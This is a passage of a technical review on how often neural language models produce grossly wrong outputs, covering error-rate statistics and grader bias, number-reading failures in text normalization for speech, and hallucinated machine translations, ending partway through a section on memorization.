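# Grossly wrong outputs in neural language models: how often they occur and why training does not remove them

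## What counts as grossly wrong, and how a rare error is counted

A neural language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT use such models to write their answers. Closely related models translate between languages, transcribe recorded speech, and prepare written text for a synthetic voice to read aloud. Most of their output is right or nearly right, but a small share is badly wrong, such as a price read out as a different price or a citation to a court case that never took place. Because these errors are rare, it is hard to measure how large that share is and whether bigger models and better training shrink it.

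### How a model produces text

The model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters) assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. After "The train leaves at", most of the probability might go to times of day, a little to "noon" or "the", and a minute amount to each of the other tokens, absurd ones included. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

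$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to make this product as high as possible for text that people wrote. In practice they minimise the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all the tokens. The first stage, pre-training, uses a very large collection of text. Post-training then uses sample answers, ratings or rewards to shape how the model responds, including how readily it attempts or declines a question. Translation and speech systems learn in much the same way, except that their probabilities also depend on an input, such as the sentence to translate or the recording to transcribe.

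A decoding rule turns a model's table of probabilities into text. The simplest rule takes the most likely token every time, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The choice of rule affects what an error rate means. Under the simplest rule, an input gives essentially the same output on every run, so the error rate is the fraction of inputs that produce an error. Under sampling, the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, so a single question has its own error rate.

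### Slips and gross errors

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gives an example of each. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies) gave 40 responses to queries about a set of documents, and 12 of the responses contained something the documents did not support. One error was a wrongly expanded acronym, which a reader with some knowledge of the subject would notice and read past. In another, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers answering a Chinese policy in kind. The cited document contained no such claim, and the answer would have misled anyone who relied on it about the lawmakers' motives.

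The first error is a slip, while the second is a grossly wrong output, one whose content is wrong enough to mislead or to be useless. Which errors count as gross depends on how the output is used, and on a prescription, a wrongly expanded acronym could be the worse of the two. Some researchers therefore score severity on a scale instead of using a single cutoff.

Published error rates often use the word "hallucination", which covers more than gross errors. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, applies it to any statement that is "incorrect, invented, or unjustified", so a wrong date counts as much as an invented event. Others use the word only for fluent output that the input or the facts do not support. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), a paper on natural language generation (NLG), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues object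 that "hallucination" describes how an error came about, which nobody can tell reliably from the output alone. They instead count "text errors", meaning particular things wrong in the text.

Some errors fit more than one type. Suppose a match summary gives player A two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. An annotator could record this as a wrong number or a wrong name. The output is equally wrong either way, but the choice changes the counts in a table of error types.

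### The denominator

Studies use different denominators to calculate error rates. Some divide by all outputs. Others divide by attempted answers, which excludes cases where the model declined to answer. Still others split each output into separate factual claims and divide by the number of claims.

A model's error rate can double when abstentions are left out of the total. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an abstention rate of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. A model that abstains on 52 of 100 questions and gets 24 wrong would have an error rate of 24% per question but 50% per attempted answer. For a model that abstains on only 1 of 100, the two rates are nearly the same. Someone judging a single answer needs the rate per attempted answer, while someone estimating how many false answers a service will give in a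 month needs the rate per question.

The error rate per claim can fall by a larger percentage than the error rate per response, because a response counts as wrong if any of its claims is false. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. For example, if a response makes ten claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, it contains at least one false claim with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Cutting the chance per claim by a third lowers that probability to 50%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

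Counting errors per response therefore penalises long answers. *HalluScore* (2026), a test with Arabic questions, found more partly wrong responses from Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, whose answers averaged more than 20 words, than from OpenAI's o3, whose answers averaged about five words and were too short to be partly right. Yet o3 was among the worst models on the test for factual errors overall, with errors in more than 80% of its responses.

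False claims can also cluster in a single answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that look up legal documents before answering, and counted the unsupported claims in each answer. These were mostly isolated, but one system built on GPT-5 produced an answer with eight unsupported claims on one set of questions and an answer with nine on another. A rate per claim averages those two answers into the whole test, and a rate per answer counts each the same as an answer with one unsupported claim. Identifying the worst outputs therefore requires the full distribution of unsupported claims per answer.

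### Selected samples

Randomly sampling outputs from ordinary use gives an estimate of the error rate in that use, but it is a slow way to find errors. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a researcher reads about a thousand outputs for each error found. Many studies therefore sample outputs where errors are likely. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that random selection gives the least biased picture of a system, while hard or low-rated samples may be more efficient.

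A sample of outputs chosen because they looked suspicious can overstate the error rate by a very large factor. Suppose 1% of a million outputs are bad, and users report 5% of the bad ones and, by mistake or out of annoyance, 0.05% of the good ones. The reports then contain 500 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so about half of the reported outputs are bad, compared with 1% of all outputs.

OpenAI has built tests from reported errors for years. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it collected real-world data flagged as not factual. Its GPT-5.4 comparison used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, and the system card for the later GPT-5.6 has a section on hallucinations in cases flagged by users. Such sets are useful for comparing two models because they produce many errors, but they don't measure how often either model goes wrong for an ordinary user.

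A test set built from an older model's failures can also overstate a newer model's improvement. A prompt may be in the set because the older model failed on it once, but if decoding involves chance, that model would sometimes succeed on a second try. A fair comparison runs both models again on the prompts and excludes the original failures from the count.

### When the count is zero

Suppose a researcher does draw outputs at random, reads 1,000 of them and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the outputs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean outputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to reject only those values of $p$ under which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

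$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if none of 1,000 outputs is grossly wrong, the true error rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would give 3,000 grossly wrong ones.

The rule comes from medical statistics. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations, and recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients. A sample with no errors is still evidence against a high error rate. *SignalCount* (2026) calculates that if the true rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors only about once in 23,000 tries.

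Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. By the 3/n rule, a model with a perfect score on it could still have a harm rate of nearly 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts. A perfect score also does little to distinguish between two low rates. The chance of getting one is 59% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and 77% if it is half that.

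Kaur still considers such tests useful for more frequent harms. About 300 prompts are enough for harms that occur once in 100 outputs, and at that rate 520 good outputs on AdvBench are stronger evidence than a single bad one would be. When the rate falls below roughly 1.3 in 1,000, the single bad output is more informative.

All of this assumes roughly independent trials. A thousand prompts made by filling names into ten templates carry much less information than a thousand different prompts.

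### Graders' mistakes

So far we have assumed a perfect grader, but human graders and judge models (language models that grade another model's outputs) make mistakes. When grossly wrong outputs are rare, grading mistakes can outnumber them.

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, a grader that catches all 100 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 good ones will flag 298 outputs, of which 198, or two thirds, are good. The reported error rate will be 3%, three times the true rate, even though the grader was right about 98% of the outputs. Measuring rarer errors requires an even more accurate grader. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of a violation present in 0.1% of items, where a grader that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the clean items produces about as many false detections as true ones.

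There is a correction, if someone has measured the grader's own error rates. Let $\pi$ be the true share of bad outputs, $s$ the share of bad outputs that the grader flags (its sensitivity) and $c$ the share of good outputs that it passes (its specificity). The flagged share is then

$$f=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \pi=\frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.0298, $s$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.98, so the formula gives the true rate of 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyse the same bias in judge models. The 2025 paper illustrates it with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge would score a model with 99% true accuracy at about 89%, and a model with 20% true accuracy at 42%.

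When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If the rate in the worked example were 3% instead of 2%, the corrected error rate would be slightly below zero. Estimating a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 outputs that careful readers have confirmed are good.

Missed errors make the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that checked the conversations of automated agents handling transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and on one data set it reported none. A count of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have separately checked some of the outputs. If those checks showed that the judge flags one bad output in five, a thousand outputs without a flag would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.5%,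 five times the limit the 3/n rule gives for a perfect grader.

Automated judges are usually checked against human graders, who also disagree with each other. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test of finding errors in scientific papers, annotators disagreed on 32 of 285 judgements, or 11%. Graders probably disagree less about gross errors than about subtle ones, but the disagreement would have to be far lower to be negligible beside an error rate of 1%. Carefully rereading every flagged output removes most false alarms with modest effort, but it doesn't find the bad outputs that the first reading missed. Where graders compare outputs with an answer key, the key may also contain mistakes.

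### How often researchers look

These corrections are useful only if someone has looked at the outputs. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tried to compile a general classification of the errors that text-generation systems make, drawing on published papers, but gave up because so few papers described any errors. They then counted how many papers included an error analysis, in which researchers identify errors in the outputs, sort them into categories and report how common each category is. They covered every paper from the International Conference on Natural Language Generation (INLG) in 2010 and 2020 and from its European counterpart (ENLG) in 2015.

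| Meeting | Papers | Papers presenting a system that generates text | Of these, mentioning any output error | Of these, with an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLG 2010 | 37 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| ENLG 2015 | 28 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| INLG 2020 | 46 | 35 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 111 | 71 | 29 | 5 |

Five papers out of 71 is 7%, and well over half mentioned no output errors. The sample is small and comes from one research community, so the exact percentage matters little. Nearly all the papers reported average scores, but these are no substitute because they don't show a system's worst outputs.

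Practice has since moved only partly in the direction the group wanted. The group's 2023 follow-up, *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, cites a later count that found error analyses in about 23% of papers from three 2021 conferences, compared with 11% at INLG 2020. Two of the three conferences were larger and more general, so some of the rise may reflect a different mix of papers. The follow-up also surveyed 72 researchers. Of the 23 who answered further questions about error analyses they had carried out, 22 would consider doing another. The main obstacle was lack of time. In 2025, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, still described manual error analysis as "often skipped in practice". They tried using language models for it instead, and the stronger models identified the right fault in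 about two thirds of nearly 300 faulty outputs.

Using models to grade outputs has become common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Judge models appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Of all the 2025 papers, including the many that used no judge, only 16% checked a judge model against human judgments. Among the 679 papers from the whole period that used a judge, 254 (37%) reported such a check. The other 425 report no measured error rates for the judge, so readers cannot correct its scores.

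## Reading numbers aloud: text normalization for speech synthesis

A text-to-speech system has to work out which words to speak before it can pronounce them. Most written words need no change, but "6 ft" has to become "six feet" and "556" "five hundred fifty six". Engineers call this step text normalization. The right reading often depends on context. "1/4" may mean January the fourth, the first of April or one fourth. Americans usually read the number in "123 pages" in full, as "one hundred twenty three", but shorten it to "one twenty three" in an address like "123 King Ave".

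The traditional solution is a set of hand-written rules. Google's Kestrel system labels each item by category, for example as a date, a sum of money or a measurement, then applies the rules for that category. Writing such rules takes expertise and a lot of time, and each language needs its own. A neural network that learned the task from examples would avoid most of this work, but examples are hard to find because nobody has a reason to publish "six feet" next to "6 ft".

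Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, got round this by running Wikipedia through Kestrel. This gave them 1.1 billion words of English and 290 million of Russian, along with Kestrel's reading of each item. A manual check of about 1,000 examples suggested that Kestrel was wrong about 0.1% of the time in English and 2.1% in Russian, so the networks also learned from some wrong readings. They offered the data to other researchers and challenged them to build a purely neural system that would never, for example, read a sum in pounds as dollars or euros.

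### What the 2016 networks got wrong

Sproat and Jaitly tried two designs based on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. In the first, one network proposed readings for an item from its characters, and a second network, a language model, chose the reading that best fitted the sentence. The second design used a single network, which took in the item's characters with three words of context on either side and produced the reading word by word.

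The single network did better, agreeing with Kestrel on 99.7% of English tokens and 99.3% of Russian ones. (A token here is a word, a punctuation mark or a whole expression such as a date.) These are its results for some of the categories:

| Category | English tokens | English accuracy | Russian tokens | Russian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 92,416 | 99.7% | 93,184 | 99.3% |
| Ordinary words | 68,029 | 99.8% | 60,747 | 99.9% |
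| Punctuation | 17,726 | 100.0% | 20,263 | 100.0% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 99.9% | 1,495 | 97.6% |
| Cardinal numbers | 1,067 | 98.9% | 2,387 | 94.0% |
| Measurements | 142 | 98.6% | 409 | 88.3% |
| Money | 36 | 97.2% | 19 | 84.2% |
| Fractions | 13 | 92.3% | 23 | 82.6% |
| Clock times | 8 | 75.0% | 8 | 75.0% |

Some of the mistakes would have seriously misled a listener. The first design read "60" as "six", "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros" and, in Russian, "16 GB" as "sixteen hours". The single network read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters" and "18:00:00Z" as "eighteen hundred cubic minutes". It also read 11/10/2008 as the tenth of October instead of the tenth of November.

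Overall accuracy barely reflects such mistakes. Ordinary words and punctuation make up 93% of the English tokens, and for nearly all of these the network only has to leave the word unchanged or insert a silence. Measurements, sums of money and clock times together make up only 0.2%. A network that misread them all would still have scored about 99.5%.

Accuracy also weights every mismatch equally. Most of the first design's errors on Russian numbers had the right value in the wrong grammatical case. A native speaker would find these odd but understand them.

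### Unrecoverable errors

*Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes unrecoverable errors from those that still let the listener work out the meaning. If a system reads "45 km" as "forty five kilometer", the listener can easily tell what was meant, but if it reads "thirty five kilometers", the listener gets the wrong distance and has no way of knowing. Reading "556" as "three hundred and fifty six" is also an unrecoverable error.

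Listeners may recognize an absurd reading as an error. Few people would believe that a computer has sixteen hours of memory, but "nine hundred million euros" sounds normal even when the amount is wrong. The most harmful misreadings are therefore often the hardest to notice, both for listeners and for anyone checking the audio without the text.

### Why the networks misread numbers

One explanation is that the training data contain too few examples of each form. In Sproat and Jaitly's English test, 99.5% of the tokens also appeared in the training data. The single network got 99.8% of these right but only 90.6% of the rest, though that is still far better than memorization alone would achieve.

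*Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks* (Pramanik and Hussain, 2018) describes a network whose unacceptable errors fell on forms that were rarer in its training data. In the English data, "kg" and "cm" each appeared more than 200 times, while "mA" and "g/cm3" appeared fewer than ten times. Only 1,941 of 273,111 cardinal numbers were above a million. The network read 14356007 as about 1.4 million, and it turned Croatian kunas, which occurred once in the training data, into yen.

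They then copied training sentences until each rare unit appeared 100 times and numbers above a million appeared 10,000 times. After retraining, unacceptable errors fell from four to none for measurements, but only from three to two for cardinal numbers. These counts are very small, but they fit how the two tasks differ. A network can learn a unit's name from repeated examples, but there are far too many large numbers to learn that way, so it has to work out the general rule.

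More text of the same kind doesn't seem to help much. When Sproat and Jaitly cut their English training data by about 99%, to 11.4 million tokens, overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The networks trained on the full and reduced data made similar mistakes.

Faulty generalization can also affect common forms. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues give the example of "April 12, 908", which a network might read as "nineteen o eight" because nearly all the years it has seen after a month and day have four digits. Networks may substitute one unit for another for a related reason. They learn similar representations for words that occur in similar contexts, which is useful for many language tasks but makes "pounds" and "euros" easy to confuse.

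A further explanation is that nothing in these networks forces the output to keep the value of the input. "Twenty kilograms" is good English even when the written text is "20 s". Zhang, Sproat and colleagues tested a remedy by training a network to reconstruct the written input from its internal states while producing the spoken words. A network that had to keep enough information to recover "123" might be less likely to output another number. Accuracy on the items that needed conversion did not change significantly, going from 90.08% to 90.10% on a large English test. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the extra training objective encouraged the network to preserve the value but didn't guarantee that it would.

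### Other network designs

Pramanik and Hussain hoped that a different kind of network would learn the rules. They used a differentiable neural computer, which can write information to a separate memory and read it back later. After training on a small fraction of the data, it agreed with Kestrel on 99.4% of English tokens and 99.3% of Russian ones. They found no unacceptable errors in dates, ordinals, clock times or strings of digits. This is fairly strong evidence for dates, because finding no such errors in the 2,832 English dates tested limits the true rate to about 0.1%. The eight English clock times are too few to show much, since a true error rate of about 30% could still produce no errors in eight.

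Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos (2019), in *A Character-Level Approach to the Text Normalization Problem*, tried to make errors easy to detect instead. Their network wrote its output letter by letter, so a mistake could produce a nonword like "fleven thousand" or an endless repetition, either of which a program could catch. More than half of its errors were endless repetitions. But accuracy was only 92.7%, and the network also read "818 households" as "eighteen households", an error a listener would not notice. The researchers traced this error to the network confusing the first 8 with the last and skipping what lay between, and suggested that its attention weights could reveal such jumps.

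### Restricting the network with a grammar

The most effective remedy was to bring back some of the rules. Sproat and Jaitly added a finite-state grammar, a set of rules that a computer can represent as a network of permitted paths from one word to the next. For "3 ha", such a grammar permits "three hectare" and "three hectares" but not "three inches". If $G(x)$ is the set of readings permitted for the written form $x$, the aim is to choose the most probable member of that set:

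$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in G(x)}P(y\mid x)$$

In practice the network still produces one word at a time, and at each step the grammar excludes any word that could not continue a permitted reading.

Zhang, Sproat and colleagues calculated the network's probabilities before applying the grammar, because removing the forbidden words first and rescaling the rest to add up to one can erase differences between readings. Suppose a network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each as the start of a reading of "123", and a probability of 0.5 that the first is complete and 0.9 that the second is. The complete readings then have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.36, so "one twenty three" ranks higher. If the forbidden words were removed before rescaling, stopping would become certain in both cases and the readings would tie.

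Such a grammar is much simpler than Kestrel, because the network still decides which reading suits the context. Sproat and Jaitly's grammar had about 150 lines of rules and a list of about 450 English expressions for money and measurements. A program learned the grammar's component for number names from a few hundred examples. The program is given the meanings of the basic number words and finds how a language combines them by adding and multiplying. In French, "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" is 4 × 20 + 10 + 7, or 97.

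Zhang, Sproat and colleagues extended this learning method to dates and other categories, and tested the result on about a million English tokens. Among the cases where the grammar changed the output, measurement errors fell from 453 to 75, cardinal-number errors from 49 to 15 and date errors from 24 to 4. Only one of the 75 remaining measurement errors was unrecoverable, when a mistake in the learned grammar turned "4 kg" into "four grams". Many of the others were harmless, like "forty five minute". The initial 453 is probably higher than usual, because expressions like "5 kilograms" appeared in this test in a format that was rare in the network's training data.

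They also used a smaller test of 540,000 tokens, which human annotators had corrected. The grammar changed 80 outputs in this test, each time correcting an unrecoverable error, such as "€90 million" read as dollars. The network alone must therefore have made at least one unrecoverable error per 6,750 tokens. With the grammar, the system made 1,536 genuine errors, or 0.28% of tokens, compared with an estimated 0.67% for Kestrel. But some of its errors were worse than Kestrel's. It still read the Roman numeral "II" as "the third" and, in rare cases, replaced a word with an unrelated one, such as "but" with "Sunday". Kestrel never made errors like these.

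### The 2022 challenge and the reply

The deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had recently argued that neural networks could do without the symbolic rules of older AI. In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting* (2022), Sproat responded by renewing the challenge to build a purely neural text normalization system that makes no unrecoverable errors. Replacing the 2019 network with BERT, a larger language model already trained on a lot of text, had improved the results but not removed these errors. Sproat doubted that more examples would be enough, since children learn number names partly through counting and explicit teaching. Still, he expected neural methods to succeed eventually.

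Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), in *A Chat About Boring Problems*, replied that large language models had already made true unrecoverable errors very rare. The group, mostly at Nvidia, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt with 28 example sentences covering the main kinds of written expression. For each new sentence, they sampled 20 answers and took the most common one. They tested the models on 7,551 Wikipedia sentences, using Kestrel's readings as the answer key.

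They also argued that comparing outputs with an answer key greatly overstates the number of errors. For example, an American phone number can correctly begin "three twelve" or "three one two", but a key usually lists only one of these. In their results, GPT-4's output differed from Kestrel's in 540 cases, but on manual inspection GPT-4 was wrong in only 108 of these and Kestrel in 174. The claim that GPT-4 made about 40% fewer errors is based on these two counts.

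| | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after manual inspection | 108 | 174 |
| Format errors | 64 | 143 |
| All other errors | 44 | about 30 |
| Unrecoverable errors | 9 | 1 |

GPT-4's whole advantage over Kestrel comes from making fewer format errors, and it made more errors of other kinds. A format error is a reading that doesn't suit the context but keeps the original information, like a date of birth read digit by digit. By the group's definition, a format error can't be unrecoverable. GPT-4 also sometimes rewrote the text, for example by changing "originally mooted" to "originally suggested".

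GPT-4 also made nine unrecoverable errors, while Kestrel made one. If the two systems were equally prone to such errors, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. GPT-4's nine errors in 7,551 sentences are a rate of 0.12%, which Zhang, Bartley and colleagues reasonably call low. But at that rate, a service that read a million such sentences a day would make about 1,200 of these errors daily.

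They note that some of the nine errors were mild. GPT-4 read "1893 - 94" as "eighteen ninety three ninety fourths", but a listener could probably still work out the years. They counted only three as egregious, including a catalogue number, "004913", that GPT-4 read as "four zero four nine one three". Kestrel's one error was also mild. It read "9/11" as "nine elevenths", which GPT-4 got right. On a stricter definition, GPT-4 might have three errors and Kestrel none, and the test is too small to show that those error rates differ.

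The reply therefore argued convincingly that earlier error counts were too high, but GPT-4 had not met Sproat's challenge. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues themselves suggested that adding some constraints could eliminate the remaining unrecoverable errors, which is close to the hybrid approach Sproat already favored.

### Newer models

Sproat has since changed his assessment. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, report that a frontier model has practically solved the problem of reading number names. So that the model could not have seen the answers in training, they invented six languages with different number systems. One put units before tens, as German does, and another changed the order of the words for multiples of a thousand, as Igbo does. They gave the model about 50 examples in each language and asked it to read 500 other numbers below a million.

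Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, performed very poorly in three of the six languages when it had to reason out the answers. When it wrote a program to produce them, almost none were entirely correct. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four languages. Its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' grammar, which treated every multiplier beginning with the digit 1 as the number one. Opus had inferred the more natural rule, and Li and Sproat concluded that it had in effect performed perfectly in all six.

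This is strong evidence that neural models can learn a number system from a few examples, although Opus had also learned from a vast amount of other text. It is weaker evidence about very rare errors. By the 3/n rule, 500 correct answers in one language are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 made unrecoverable errors at a rate of 0.12% per sentence. A system with the same error rate per item would answer all 500 correctly more than half the time. The test also left out dates, money, measurements and cases where the right reading depends on context.

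Speech products still make many mistakes with these other forms. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) tested seven commercial systems on 800 artificial Chinese news sentences containing 992 expressions to check. Three speech recognizers transcribed the audio, and a reading counted as right or wrong if at least two agreed. The best system got 87.9% right, while five of the seven scored between 24% and about 60%. Some of the shortfall reflects unclear transcripts, since Microsoft's Azure scored 75.6% but had no confirmed misreadings. Google's system, however, had 255 confirmed misreadings. It failed on all 224 sports scores, mostly by reading a score like 96-91 as a range, "ninety-six to ninety-one".

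The test concentrated on difficult expressions, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary news. The products may also use hand-written rules, so the errors may not come from a neural network. A system that misreads every sports score is easier to fix than one that occasionally gets a number wrong, because an engineer can find the pattern and add a rule.

Results are similar for models that go directly from text to sound. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a test with items such as prices, serial numbers, email addresses and scientific formulas, in which a judge model checked transcripts against lists of acceptable readings. The best system got 68.7% right in Chinese and 65.7% in English. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues warned in 2019 that grammars would be hard to apply to such models, because they output a sound wave and produce no intermediate text to restrict.

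A developer can instead have a language model rewrite the text before another model speaks it. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) found that rewriting with GPT-4.1-mini significantly improved the speech, though some errors remained. A rule-based tool sometimes made the speech worse, for example by turning "$1,890.125375" into a phrase with "point one dollars" in the middle. In *Ready to Speak* (2026), using a language model to rewrite a chatbot's answers doubled the processing time.

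For most languages, hand-written rules may remain the practical choice for a while. *VietNormalizer* (2026) argues that the training data for neural normalization doesn't exist for most of the world's 7,000 languages, but a native speaker with linguistic training can write basic rules in a few days. The success of Opus 4.8 suggests that a language model could also write the rules. In one version of Li and Sproat's experiment, it wrote a program for the number system and then ran it. A developer could check such a program once and then use it without the risk that a network will occasionally substitute another number.

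## Machine translation: outputs unrelated to the source

Translation systems can also swap one unit for another. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) found in *SALTED* that Google's system had translated advice to stay 6 feet apart into German as 6 metres. Sometimes a system fails more drastically and produces a sentence almost unrelated to the source. Translation researchers usually reserve the word "hallucination" for these outputs, so a wrong unit or a missing clause doesn't count as one, however harmful.

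### Detached and oscillatory outputs

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives examples from a German-English system. One German sentence complained that bus and underground tickets were too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The system translated it as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." This is a detached output, meaning fluent text that is largely or wholly unrelated to the source. That translation kept the mention of Stockholm, but another kept nothing from its source, turning an invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view into a remark about friendly staff.

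An oscillatory output repeats a word or phrase over and over. A sentence explaining the philosophical term "aporia" became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Even a reader who knows no German can see that this is wrong, but that reader has no reason to doubt the sentence about the hotel.

### Searching 1.3 million translations

To find such errors in ordinary conditions, Guerreiro and colleagues trained a standard model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs. They removed doubtful pairs from the remaining third and had the model translate the rest. This produced about 1.3 million translations, too many to read, so they used several automatic detectors to pick out suspicious ones.

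Some detectors looked for repeated phrases, or for one translation shared by several different sources. Others examined how much weight the model gave to each source word, or compared the output with a human translation. The simplest used the model's own confidence, the average log-probability of the $L$ tokens in its translation $y$ of a source $x$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},x)$$

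Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations. For most detectors, the sample included the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 chosen at random from roughly the worst 0.4%. The translators judged 2,048 translations correct, found lesser errors in 1,073, and labelled 294 as hallucinations, of which 208 were detached and 86 oscillatory.

The model's confidence was the best detector that needed no human translation, and it did about as well as COMET, a neural quality score that does need one. A version of COMET that works without a human translation found ordinary errors well but missed most of the hallucinations. The repeated-phrase detector had no false positives, but it caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory outputs. The comparison excludes any hallucination that every detector missed, because nobody read the unflagged translations.

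### How often it happens in ordinary text

The 294 hallucinations are 9% of the translations that people read, but 0.023% of all 1.3 million translations. The true rate for this system must be higher than 0.023%, because people read only some of the suspicious translations. The 9% mostly reflects how well the detectors picked out hallucinations.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, report much higher shares, with 27% of English-Chinese outputs and 45% of German-English outputs detached in their test sets. They needed many bad examples to test detectors on, so they took models trained largely on news and similar text and had them translate unfamiliar material, TED talks in one case and European Union legislation in the other. They then picked mostly outputs with low quality scores, adding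 only about 50 at random to each set.

They also ran the English-Chinese model on 10,000 randomly chosen news sentences. One of their two best combinations of detectors flagged 9 translations, of which 8 were real hallucinations, and the other flagged 12, of which 10 were real. Either count is about 0.1% of the sentences, compared with 27% of the same model's translations in the test set. The 0.1% is again a minimum, because the detectors may have missed some.

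How researchers choose a sample can also change which detector looks best. On these test sets, the model's confidence was no better than guessing for English-Chinese and worse than guessing for German-English. Xu and colleagues noticed that a model can assign a low probability to a faithful translation with rare words and a high probability to a translation that uses common words but is unrelated to the source. Such cases may matter more in a test set with many unfamiliar words.

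The best estimate of the rate in ordinary text comes from Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They used ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter language model already adapted for translation, to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. A second model scored how closely each translation matched its source in meaning. Among translations that scored below the chosen cutoff, native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones.

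By this measure, ALMA-7B-R hallucinated in 0.01% of translations into German, 0.04% into Czech and Russian, 0.08% into Icelandic and 0.46% into Chinese. The average is 0.127%, or about 1 in 800, but it depends heavily on the cutoff. Two looser cutoffs gave averages of 0.34% and 1.07%, though these include more doubtful cases.

The figure for German has some independent support. Raunak and colleagues (2022) ran a million English news sentences through the system that won a major 2021 translation competition, and their detector found 108 hallucinations in the German output, also a rate of about 0.01%. They designed the detector to avoid false alarms, even if it missed many errors. In 100,000 sentences, it found five hallucinations from Microsoft's commercial system and none from Google's or Amazon's.

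### Memorized examples

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) tested two explanations for why a system that translates well can produce output unrelated to the source. The first draws on computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's theory that models need to memorize some rare training examples because the training data contains too few similar ones to learn a pattern from. A memorized translation might depend on the exact wording of the source, so that a small change to the source would make the model fail.

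To measure memorization, they trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. For each pair $i$, they compared how well the models reproduced its translation when the pair was in their training data and when it wasn't:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\overline{M}_{\text{with }i}-\overline{M}_{\text{without }i}$$

Here $\overline{M}$ is the average overlap between the model's translation and the human one. A high value means the models could translate the sentence only if they had seen it.

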